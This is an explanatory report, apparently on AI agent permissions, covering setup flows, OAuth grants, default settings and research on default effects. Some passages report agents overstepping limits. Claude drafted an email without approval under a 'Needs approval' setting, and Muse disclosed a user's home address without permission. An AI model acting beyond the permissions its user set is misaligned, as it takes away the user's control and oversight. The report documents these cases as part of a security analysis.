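# How setup and migration screens grant AI agents their access

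## What does an AI agent receive when it is set up?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. A tool here means one operation that a program or online service offers, such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents similarly, as language models combined with other components that call and execute external tools.

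What an agent can do to someone's affairs depends on its access as much as on its skill. However capable a model is, it needs access to a mailbox to delete messages there, and with full access even a mediocre model can delete them all. People grant much of this access in a setup flow, the screens they go through when first installing an agent or connecting it to accounts. Existing users may instead go through a migration flow, the steps that move them, with their data and settings, to a new product, version or default.

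Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A service runs a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with a description of each. The agent's application fetches the list and calls a tool by name, filling in details such as the recipient of a message. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) points out that agents can discover tools while running, so the set may change after setup, and that no central authority checks whether a tool's description matches what it does. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month and that the directory for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, lists over 950 servers.

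### One setup, screen by screen

Ruth buys stock for a furniture importer. She wants help with supplier emails, so she installs an assistant named Tern on her work laptop. Ruth and Tern are invented, but the mechanisms below are real.

Tern first asks Ruth to sign in with her work account. A bare sign-in passes only her name, her email address and proof that the company's login system has authenticated her. At some companies, signing in also gives the agent access to outside services. In June 2026 the Model Context Protocol project declared stable an extension that lets an administrator approve connectors for a whole organisation. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as email, calendar or file storage. When an employee first logs in, the agent's software obtains a signed statement of identity from the company's login system and exchanges it for access to each approved service,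 with no consent screen. Ruth's employer has approved its project tracker this way, so Tern can use the tracker before she has consented.

Tern then asks for access to a folder on the laptop and suggests Documents, which Ruth accepts. The operating system lets Tern's program open, change and delete whatever the folder holds, including files she adds later, without giving it a key. How long this access lasts depends on the product. In one desktop agent that Michael and Roesner tested, old sessions kept their folder access when someone reopened them.

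The next screen comes from the company's mail provider. It lists mail, calendar and cloud files, and Ruth clicks Allow. She has made an OAuth grant: permission for one service to act in a person's account at another, held as a token instead of a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, illustrates the idea with a printing service that fetches a customer's photos from another site without ever learning the customer's password. For Ruth it works like this:

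1. Tern sends her browser to the provider with a list of scopes. A scope is the named range of data or actions that the grant covers.
2. The provider checks that she is Ruth, shows her the list and waits for a click.
3. After the click, the provider sends Tern a short code, which Tern exchanges for an access token and usually a refresh token.
4. Tern attaches the access token to every request. The provider compares the request with the token's scope and accepts or refuses it, without asking Ruth.
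5. When the access token runs out, Tern presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, again without asking Ruth.

Scopes vary widely in how much access they grant, and a line of text on the screen does little to convey the difference. Google describes one Gmail scope as "Send email on your behalf" and another, which Tern requests, as "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail".

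The refresh token determines how long an OAuth grant really lasts. Access tokens are short-lived, with a typical range of several hours to a couple of weeks according to *Access Token Lifetime*, a guide for developers. Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Watson's draft would let providers state how long a user's authorisation has left. Some providers set their own limits. According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), Google's refresh tokens can stop working after six months of disuse, after the user revokes them, or after a password change if they cover Gmail. The disuse limit does not affect an agent that checks mail every morning.

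Tern now offers to import Ruth's browser data to save her time. When she clicks Import, Tern copies her bookmarks, history, saved passwords and the cookies that keep her signed in to websites. This is the crudest grant in the setup, and close to the practice that OAuth's designers wanted to end. Hardt explains that a third party holding a password gains overly broad access, because the owner can't limit how long the access lasts or which parts of the account it covers. The owner also can't cut off one third party without changing the password, which cuts off all the others. With Ruth's password for a supplier's ordering site, Tern can do anything there that she can. If she saved her bank login in the same browser, Tern copies that too.

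She then saves the company card so that Tern can reorder fabric samples, and leaves the box for a monthly limit empty. A saved card has a weakness that *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes in OAuth scopes. A scope can permit an agent to make transfers, but it can't restrict the agent to transferring $100 to Bob, because it covers only the type of action. In the paper's simulations, every call with an altered amount or recipient passed a scope-based check. A spending limit would reduce Ruth's possible loss but wouldn't remove this weakness. With a $500 limit, Tern could still pay $499 when instructed to pay $100.

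The last screen shows a permission mode and a Continue button. A permission mode is a setting that determines whether a person, a model or nobody reviews the agent's actions. Tern's maker has preselected automated review, in which a second model allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Anthropic now ships its coding agent, Claude Code, with a similar starting mode. Ruth clicks Continue and so accepts the default, the setting that applies when a person makes no choice. If the maker had wanted her to decide, it could have used an active choice, a screen that preselects nothing and requires an answer before the person can continue.

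### Reach, permitted actions and review

Ruth's screens determined what Tern can reach, what it may do there and who reviews each action. People easily confuse these. Tern can still reach the same mail, files and card after a user switches it to asking before every action, even though the user may feel that its access has shrunk. The documentation for Claude Code makes a similar distinction. Permission modes determine whether the agent asks, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands, helps determine what an action can touch once it runs.

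| Screen | What Tern can reach | What it may do there | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sign-in | The company's project tracker | Whatever Ruth's role allows | The administrator withdraws access, or her role changes |
| Folder | Everything in Documents | Open, change and delete files | Ruth withdraws it, if Tern offers a way |
| OAuth screen | All mail, the calendar, cloud files | Read, write, send and delete | Ruth revokes it, or the provider's limits apply |
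| Browser import | Every site with a saved password or live cookie | Anything Ruth can do when signed in | She changes each password and ends each session |
| Payment card | The card's available credit | Buy from any shop that accepts it | The card expires, or someone removes it |
| Permission mode | Nothing new | Nothing new | Someone changes the mode |

Only the last of these screens concerned review, and it added no access. The industry's controls fall into similar categories. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 16 let people configure scope, 14 let them specify policies and 15 ask for approval at runtime. The categories match only roughly, because an OAuth scope often sets both what an agent can reach and what it can do there. A permission, in the general sense, is any rule that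 lets an agent use a kind of data or take a kind of action.

Even careful answers on the setup screens don't specify what the user will want from a particular task. Suppose Ruth asks Tern to decline a supplier's invitation, and Tern declines it, deletes the thread and cancels her subscription to the supplier's price list. Her mail grant permits all three actions, but she asked only for the first. The other two are overreach, which means actions by an agent that go beyond what the user's task called for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Ruth's setup screens could not make that separation because she had not yet given Tern a task.

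### One click and many actions

All of Ruth's grants are standing grants, which stay in force until they expire or someone withdraws them. If Tern checks her mail every ten minutes through an eight-hour day, it makes 48 checks a day and about 12,000 in a year of 250 working days. Her single click on Allow covers all of them. If access tokens last four hours, Tern also renews its token about 500 times a year without her seeing it. *Authorization use cases* (Chen et al., 2026) observes that OAuth assumes a user who is present and approves a fixed set of scopes upfront, whereas agents carry delegated authority over extended periods.

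A runtime prompt is a request for approval shown just before an agent acts. It might be for sending a particular reply to a supplier, and a plain yes approves only that reply. Ruth would have to answer 48 prompts a day to supervise the mail checks alone, so makers have a legitimate reason to settle permissions early. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's prompts had developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

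The contrast is less clear than the arithmetic suggests because some prompts include an option to stop asking, and a person who picks it creates a standing grant in the middle of a task. The number of actions is also a poor measure of the stakes, since one approved payment to a fraudster can harm Ruth more than 12,000 readings of her inbox would.

### The claim and what would test it

The claim to be tested is that AI agents receive their largest grants of power in setup and migration flows, and not through deliberate choices. The claim has one part about timing and another about deliberation, and one can be true without the other. For example, a user who studies every setup screen and picks each option on purpose fits the first part but contradicts the second. Ruth's project tracker is harder to classify because the administrator, rather than the user, chose that grant deliberately.

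"Largest" also needs a measure. It could mean the share of an agent's actions that run under a given grant, or the worst outcome the grant would allow, whether or not it ever happens. The browser import might score very high on the second measure even if it scores low on the first for years. Evidence that holds on both measures would be much more persuasive than evidence that holds on only one.

The claim about timing gains support if current agents request broad scopes when they are first connected, if makers preselect permissive modes, and if the resulting access lasts for months. Migration flows would add support where a maker changes a setting for many existing users at once.

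The most direct evidence about deliberation is the default effect, the rise in the share of people who end up with an option when it is made the default. In a made-up example, 30% of users have automated review when they must pick a mode themselves, and 80% have it when the maker preselects it. The preselection therefore decided the mode for about half of all users. Dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer or deceive people into choices they would not otherwise make, would also count as evidence. An example is a bright button to accept everything beside a refusal in small grey type. A default can exist without a dark pattern, and a maker can also preselect the narrowest option.

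The best evidence against the timing part of the claim would be agents that start with little access and gain more as tasks require it. This is technically possible. Google advises developers to request calendar access only when a user presses a button to add an event. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026) provides for something similar. When a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the server lists the scopes it needs, and the agent's software can ask the user to grant them. If most agents work this way, people grant access in small pieces as each task calls for it, and the claim is wrong about when agents gain power.

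However, two details in the specification can broaden an agent's access. If a server names no scopes at first connection, the software should request every scope on the server's published list. The list is meant to be a minimum, but the server's developer decides what it includes. Each later request also repeats the scopes requested before, so access tends to accumulate.

The claim would also be weaker if people often return to their settings and narrow them, or if the widest permissions come from users who get tired of prompts and switch them off mid-task. Effective review would make the claim less important, but not false. For example, Tern's access to the company card is less alarming if a reviewer reliably stops the purchases Ruth never asked for.

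## What do current agents ask for and switch on by default?

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up five commercial agents and tested their permission settings. Two of them, Claude and ChatGPT, are chatbots that connect to outside accounts. Two others, Claude Cowork from Anthropic and Codex from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, work with files on the user's own computer. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, uses a web browser on a remote machine.

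Each test began in a clean environment with a new account. The researchers gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder, then asked them to do ordinary tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the agents could still do the tasks.

Most of these agents asked before acting. By default, Claude and Codex asked the user to approve actions. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off or to approve anything in advance. Codex also had an automated review setting, which was off by default and applied to every tool in the session once the user enabled it. The evidence as of June therefore suggests that makers do not routinely preselect permissive modes.

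Asking by default only protects people if the setting works as labelled. Claude offered three choices for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed a request tagged as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, much weaker than the log entry. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

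The harm here was small, since the testers had asked for a draft and anyone can delete one. The bigger problem was that users couldn't turn the behaviour off, so a person who wanted Claude to ask every time had to block the tool altogether.

ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. It took actions there, such as opening Gmail, without the permission ChatGPT otherwise needed. A user could presumably have restricted the Gmail connector and still left Gmail accessible through the browser.

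Access was hard to withdraw in Claude Cowork. New sessions didn't inherit folder permissions from earlier ones. But old sessions stayed in the history and regained their access when someone reopened them, even though a warning in the app implied that starting a new task would end the old task's permission to delete files. The only permanent ways the researchers found to withdraw access were to use the operating system's controls, where those exist, or to uninstall the app.

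A walkthrough is a good way to find out what a careful user can and can't do. Because the researchers are the only users, it can't show how many people accept the defaults, how long they look at a screen or whether they later change a setting. It also describes the products at one point in time, and at least one of them changed soon afterward.

### ChatGPT's new default

In June 2026, OpenAI's developer changelog announced that ChatGPT users could have connected apps ask every time, only before changing something, or only before making an important change. By the end of August, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* listed four levels: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The low-risk level is the default unless another policy overrides it. Within about three months, ChatGPT went from asking about every action to running some actions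 without asking by default. Anthropic has moved the same way with Claude Code, which now starts in automated review.

How permissive the default is depends on what counts as low risk, which OpenAI explains mostly by example. Actions that "may require additional review" include sending an email, editing or deleting a file, changing sharing settings and buying something. A user who accepts the default therefore doesn't know exactly which actions will produce a prompt. However, the standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", though that option may be available for an individual app or account.

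People can also loosen the setting during a task. ChatGPT's approval card sometimes includes an "Always allow" button, which lets supported future actions run without further prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces, or for actions that need an extra safety review. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on authorisation in MCP, points out that choosing "Always Allow" for an email tool silently authorises all future emails, whatever the recipient or attachment. People make these large standing grants after setup, which counts against the part of the claim about timing.

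None of these levels changes what ChatGPT can reach. OpenAI warns that changing a permission doesn't disconnect an app or revoke access the user has already granted. To stop future access, the user has to open the app's page in settings and disconnect the account.

### Surveys of more products

*Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* covers 18 commercial web agents, a larger sample than the five above. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the permission schemes lacked granularity, and options for revoking access were deceptive or missing. Zhang and Wang also found that the "system-level" authorisations that take effect are broader than the "interaction-level" authorisations that users select.

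Ruth would face such a gap if she told Tern never to send mail. The token from her mail provider would still permit sending, so she would rely entirely on Tern's software to follow the instruction.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) covered more products in less depth. The researchers picked 18 companies from rankings of the largest technology firms, the most valuable AI firms and the most used chatbots, and studied 30 of their products. In October 2026 they collected each product's privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation. A language model retrieved most of the pages, and the researchers checked every one by hand. They found 788 documented settings and actions that let a user, administrator or developer stop or limit something. The denominators below vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

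| Documented control | Products with at least one |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |

The shares for reach and approval are close to what Wang and colleagues found in April in the 21 systems they studied. The two teams used different samples, so their agreement makes the numbers more believable.

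The figure for revocation is much lower, at 11 of 28 products (39%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 24% to 58% using Kochar and colleagues' method. Their category also combines revoking access with clearing the agent's working state, so some of the other 17 products may still have a disconnect button. Still, the result is consistent with the missing revocation options in Zhang and Wang's sample and with Cowork's persistent folders.

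The audit's main finding on defaults is that companies disclose little about them. Only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented starting state, and the share was 19% for opt-outs that a person must request from the company. Someone who reads the help pages before installing an agent will therefore often not learn what is already on. Kochar and colleagues reviewed only documentation and didn't test whether the controls work. They viewed everything from the United States and may have missed material behind logins or enterprise contracts.

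### Designs that would ask for less at setup

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems from 2024 to 2026, eight of them peer-reviewed. Several would grant permissions for each task instead of at setup. Five require no settings from the user and predict a policy from context, usually including the user's request. Another, MiniScope, uses optimisation to compute the smallest necessary set of privileges. With a design like this, if the user asked the agent to decline a supplier's invitation, it might be able to answer that one message and do nothing else in the mailbox.

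Claude did something similar when it inferred permission for the email draft, but in this case the user had picked a setting that ruled it out.

Twelve of the proposals keep the user's work low, eleven define their policies formally, and twelve have deterministic enforcement. Enforcement counts as deterministic here if ordinary code checks each action, so the same action always gets the same answer, or if the user decides. No system does all three. PRUDENTIA comes close, with formal policies and deterministic enforcement, but it prompts the user on every query, which is the burden that led makers towards automated review.

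The research proposals also handle withdrawal poorly. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two more learn from the user's decisions to allow or deny an action, with no way to undo what they have learned. The commercial agents generally did better here, despite the problem with Cowork, so companies are not simply ignoring good designs from the research. Researchers have concentrated on narrow grants and reliable enforcement, and have mostly neglected the user's need to change or revoke permissions months later.

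### Muse, dots and browsers

The newest consumer agents are meant to work without waiting for instructions, which affects what they need at setup. OpenAI released its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The approval covers the refund request, but the dot must already have had some record of the purchase to notice the price cut.

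*dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, says each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The user chooses which apps to connect, but a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT for two years therefore gives a new dot a good deal of information before connecting any apps. Memory has its own controls, separate from ChatGPT's app permissions. The user decides what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

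Meta introduced its personal agent, Muse, the same month. Before the launch, Android Authority reported that Muse might connect to Gmail, Google Calendar, health apps, card providers and bank accounts. According to Meta's account in Fast Company Middle East, users choose which apps to connect and, for email, whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. They can change the access or disconnect a service later.

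Permissions for Meta's AI agent Muse can be limited to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). When Muse suggests an action, a component called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving them without thinking.

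As Meta describes them, these options are finer-grained than ChatGPT's four levels. But a list of options doesn't show which one the setup screen preselects, and a narrow option makes little difference if hardly anyone picks it. Options also don't guarantee good behaviour. In Muse's first month, the Guardian reported that the agent had given out a user's home address without permission. The default for training data is fairly clear. Users can opt out of having Meta train its models on their interactions, which implies that Meta may use the interactions of people who do nothing.

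Meta also links its accounts to Manus, another agent. According to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*, signing up for Manus with a Facebook account connects it to Accounts Center, Meta's hub for account settings, and shares the person's information there with Manus. Unlike Ruth's bare sign-in to Tern, this one also grants access to data. To undo it, the person has to find the Manus connection under "Your information and permissions" in Accounts Center.

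Agentic browsers, in which an agent clicks and types on web pages, can do a lot without any connector. If the user is signed in to a site, the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. The most important grant of access may therefore be an ordinary login, which has no permission screen. Kochar and colleagues counted 20 documented controls in Perplexity's Comet browser and 19 in Google's Gemini for Workspace and Chrome. Those totals include privacy settings of all kinds, so they are a poor measure of what either product can do when someone first opens it.

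### When an administrator decides for everyone

At work, an agent's maker sets the defaults for many of these choices, and an administrator keeps or changes them before an employee opens it. OpenAI's defaults depend on which plan the employer bought. In ChatGPT Business, apps are on unless the administrator turns them off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. A new Enterprise or Edu workspace starts with a selected set of apps, and further apps are generally off until an administrator enables them. Actions in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, for example, are on by default in Business and off in Enterprise.

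OpenAI was less cautious with dots. Enterprise administrators had to switch them on during a preview, but since 18 November 2026 dots have been available by default unless the administrator opts out. Each employee still has to create a dot and choose its apps, so the default alone doesn't connect one to anyone's mailbox.

An administrator can also approve access for actions that ChatGPT can't perform yet. Some actions in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint need permissions that a Microsoft administrator must grant for the whole organisation. The ChatGPT administrator first chooses which permissions to request from a list, which can include permissions for actions marked "Upcoming". Microsoft's confirmation screen then allows only accepting the whole selection or cancelling.

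Before anyone can use that access, administrators must separately enable the actions, and employees may have to connect their own accounts. An app can gain new actions after the original review, and an administrator can choose to enable all of these, only those that read data, or none. Choosing "none" leaves existing actions on and doesn't withdraw any consent already given to Microsoft.

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing work inside companies, lets organisations build their own agents. Its *Define security controls for an AI agent*, updated in March 2026, explains that an agent by default runs as the person who invokes it and has that person's roles. A role is a set of permissions, usually tied to a job. Suppose a personnel manager with roles for salaries, leave and recruitment asks an agent to book a day off. The agent would have all of her roles, so it could read everyone's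 salary even though the task has nothing to do with pay. If a warehouse worker invoked the same agent, it would have access to far less.

ServiceNow addresses this with role masking, which restricts the agent to roles an administrator has approved. If only the leave role were approved, the manager's agent couldn't open the salary data. ServiceNow requires masking for agents that run as the invoking user, but an administrator with elevated access can lift the requirement for a particular agent by ticking "allow all roles", which ServiceNow advises against.

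An administrator can instead give the agent a dedicated identity with its own roles. Those roles may allow more than the user's own, so the warehouse worker might get information through the agent that he couldn't open himself. In either case, the employee using the agent did not choose its access, though the administrator may have considered it carefully.

The table below gives the access, default and means of withdrawal for the main products, with the date of each observation.

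| Product | Access | Default | How to withdraw or narrow it | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Accounts the user connects | Asks, but approved some actions itself | Block the tool or revoke the connection | June–July 2026, Michael and Roesner |
| Claude Cowork | Folders the user selects | New sessions start without earlier folder access | Operating system controls or uninstalling | June 2026, Michael and Roesner |
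| ChatGPT agent mode | Websites, through a remote browser | Acts without permission settings | No setting found | June 2026, Michael and Roesner |
| ChatGPT with apps | Accounts the user connects | Low-risk actions run without asking | Disconnect the account in settings | August 2026, OpenAI |
| Muse | Apps the user selects | Asks before more sensitive actions | Change the access or disconnect the service | September 2026, Axios and Fast Company Middle East |
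| dots | ChatGPT memory and connected apps | Memory included; available in Enterprise unless the administrator opts out | Pause the dot; administrators can opt out | December 2026, OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Business | Apps for the whole workspace | Apps on | Administrator disables the app | Undated, OpenAI |
| ServiceNow agents | Data open to the invoking user | Runs with that user's roles | Administrator limits the approved roles | March 2026, ServiceNow |

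## How strongly do defaults decide what people end up with?

A default changes the outcome only for people who keep it and would otherwise have chosen something else. Measuring this effect therefore requires comparing two similar groups that see the same options with different defaults. The best-known studies that do this cover retirement saving, organ donation and consent to emails.

### Pensions, organs and emails

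The most influential evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees who wanted a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account in the United States, had to sign up for it. From then on, the company enrolled new hires automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, once each group had 3 to 15 months of service. In the earlier group, 37% were in the plan, compared with 86% in the later group.

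The company didn't assign employees to the groups at random, and the comparison is a little unfair to the earlier group. The company used to make new employees wait a year before joining, and it had lifted that rule for the earlier group only three months before the count. A year after the count, 49% of that group had joined. That still leaves a gap of about 37 points, so the short sign-up period can't explain most of the effect.

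Among the later hires, 61% also kept exactly the company's default settings, with 3% of pay going entirely into the money market fund. Only 1% of earlier hires had chosen that combination. The default probably led some people to save less. Madrian and Shea calculated that about 53% of new hires would have been saving 3% if the default had only drawn in employees who would otherwise have saved nothing. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new hire in eight had accepted a rate they would not have picked.

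Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Consent was 82% when people had to opt out, 42% when they had to opt in, and 79% when there was no default. Since the opt-out and no-default figures are so close, the default seems to have worked mainly by reducing consent when people had to opt in. Differences between European countries were even larger. Consent ranged from 4% to 28% where people had to opt in, and from 86% to almost 100% where the law presumed it.

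These national figures measure legal status, not transplants. According to *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the research, presumed consent is only one of the factors that affect how many organs people donate, and hospitals also need the infrastructure to use them. A default can determine what a register contains but have much less influence on what happens afterwards.

The experiment has been replicated, but with a much smaller effect. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated it as part of a study with 1,920 participants. With an opt-out default, 73.5% consented, compared with 62.5% with an opt-in default. The gap was 11 percentage points, compared with 40 in the original.

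Email consent is closer to a software setup screen, but the evidence is weaker. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Consent was 48% with an empty box marked "Notify me" and 96% with an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me". The boxes differed in wording as well as default, so the researchers tested the two separately in another experiment, with 235 people and Yes and No buttons. With the positive wording, consent was 89% when Yes was preselected, 89% when nothing was, and 60% when No was. In *On site*, Bellman, Johnson and Lohse told businesses that the right mix of wording and default could almost guarantee the consent of nearly every visitor.

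Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated the button experiment and found no default effect overall. With the positive wording, preselecting Yes raised consent by less than five percentage points. With the negative wording, preselecting No, the answer that gave consent, lowered it by six. The wording had a much larger effect. Under "Notify me", 92% consented, compared with 29% under "Do NOT notify me", where the other 71% clicked Yes. In a version about organ donation leaflets, most people clicked No under both wordings. Many participants had apparently missed the "NOT", so the software recorded a choice they hadn't meant to make.

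### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, group the explanations under ease, endorsement and endowment.

Keeping a default setting takes less effort than changing it, since people who change it must first work out what to change it to. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, the share of automatically enrolled employees who were saving on settings they had chosen themselves rose from 7% to 37% over the first 15 months. This suggests that people were slowly getting round to a task they had put off.

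Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea looked for this among employees who had joined the company before it introduced a default, and who therefore always had to choose their own investments. Those who signed up for the plan after the change were much more likely to pick the money market fund, the default for newer employees, than those who had signed up before it. Saving effort can't explain this, because both groups had to make a choice. The employees who signed up later may differ in other ways, such as knowing less about investing, but the more natural explanation is that they took the default as advice from the company.

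Through endowment, the default becomes the reference point, so people judge other options by what they would lose by leaving it, and losses weigh more than equal gains. An employee already saving 3% may feel that opting out means giving up part of a pension, while a colleague who never enrolled doesn't feel that she is losing anything.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies where the default worked through endorsement or endowment. Those studies also differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

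A setup screen makes the default easy to accept. On Tern's last screen, Ruth could click Continue, or she could stop and learn what each permission mode does. An article from Columbia Business School on the work of Eric Johnson, one of the researchers behind the organ donation and email studies, uses clicking "next" during a software installation as an example of accepting a default. Users are also likely to treat the default as an endorsement, since the maker knows the product and a new user doesn't, though some will suspect that the maker chose what suits the maker. The reference point should matter least in a first installation, because Ruth has no earlier setting to lose, and more in a migration flow, where she has one.

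### How large is the average effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points compared with opt-in defaults.

This average is a poor guide to any particular default. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were too close to zero to tell and two were clearly negative. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The confidence interval around the average implies that true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.58. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.45, a noticeable backfire, and 1.8, a very large effect in the intended direction. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021)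 contrast this spread with earlier researchers' description of default effects as "powerful and law-like".

Averages can also be too high because disappointing results stay unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Adding estimates for the apparently missing results raised the average to 0.80, but they advised caution because such tests can be misleading when studies differ this much.

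Researchers have argued more fiercely about publication bias in studies of nudges in general. A nudge, such as a default, changes how people encounter a choice without removing options or changing prices much. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, reported an average effect size of d = 0.43 and moderate publication bias. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), which revisits their data, counts 447 effects from 212 publications. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that after correcting for publication bias, they found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions at all. An average across pension enrolment and calorie labels, for example, doesn't help predict the effect of either.

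Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, which found that nudges had larger effects in published academic studies than in trials run by US government nudge units.

This criticism concerns nudges as a whole, so it doesn't show that defaults fail. Defaults also have an advantage over most other nudges because they take effect when people do nothing, while a reminder or a label has to get somebody to act. Still, the organ donation effect shrank by almost three quarters in a larger sample, and the email effect largely vanished, so 27 points seems like a generous estimate for an ordinary default.

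### What happened to the savings

Early results can also mislead because people keep making decisions afterwards. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. It compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research encouraged people to do, gives an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. When their later behaviour is included, the gain is 0.6%.

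Part of the difference arose because employees without automatic enrolment caught up by raising their own contributions faster than the others did. People also changed jobs before earning the right to keep their employer's contributions, and they cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a firm.

Many people also refused the yearly increases. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but it had mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans where Choi and colleagues could observe acceptance on the date of each increase, 43% of people accepted the first, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in the 21 plans may have been more aware of each date. If so, people abandon a default sooner when they are repeatedly reminded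 of it.

As with pensions, a user who starts with a cautious setting can catch up by loosening it later, and one who starts with a permissive setting can opt out by tightening it. Job changes and cashed-out pensions have no close equivalent in an agent's settings.

### A search engine experiment

The best evidence on software defaults comes from a field experiment on search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They analyzed the 1,461 participants who kept the extension for two months, nearly all of whom used Google at the start.

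Some Google users only had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help setting it. Just 1.2% chose to switch to Microsoft's Bing. Most already had Google as their default, but they also wanted it, or at least thought they did. So when most people keep a default, that doesn't prove the default determined their choice.

The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody then reminded them to change back. Among those who had switched, Bing's share of searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Many people therefore kept using Bing, although almost nobody chose it when asked.

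Inertia only partly explained why people stayed with Bing. In an exit survey of those in this group who had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. The default had led them to try a search engine they wouldn't have tried on their own. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that the effort of switching was negligible, but that 34% of users never gave the choice any attention. This suggests that a shorter route to the settings page wouldn't have helped much.

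These participants knew their default had changed, because they had accepted money to change it. Someone who clicks through a setup flow may not know a setting exists, which should make the default more persistent. But choosing a search engine is a low-stakes decision. A payment of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share to 31% for two weeks, and people might guard access to their bank account more carefully.

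Research on privacy settings gives little reason to expect people to change defaults. *Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, by Kormylo and Adjerid, cites a study of a programme that let Americans opt out of targeted advertising. People used it for only 0.23% of ad impressions. But the study counted ads rather than people, and it doesn't show how many people wanted to opt out.

### A simple model
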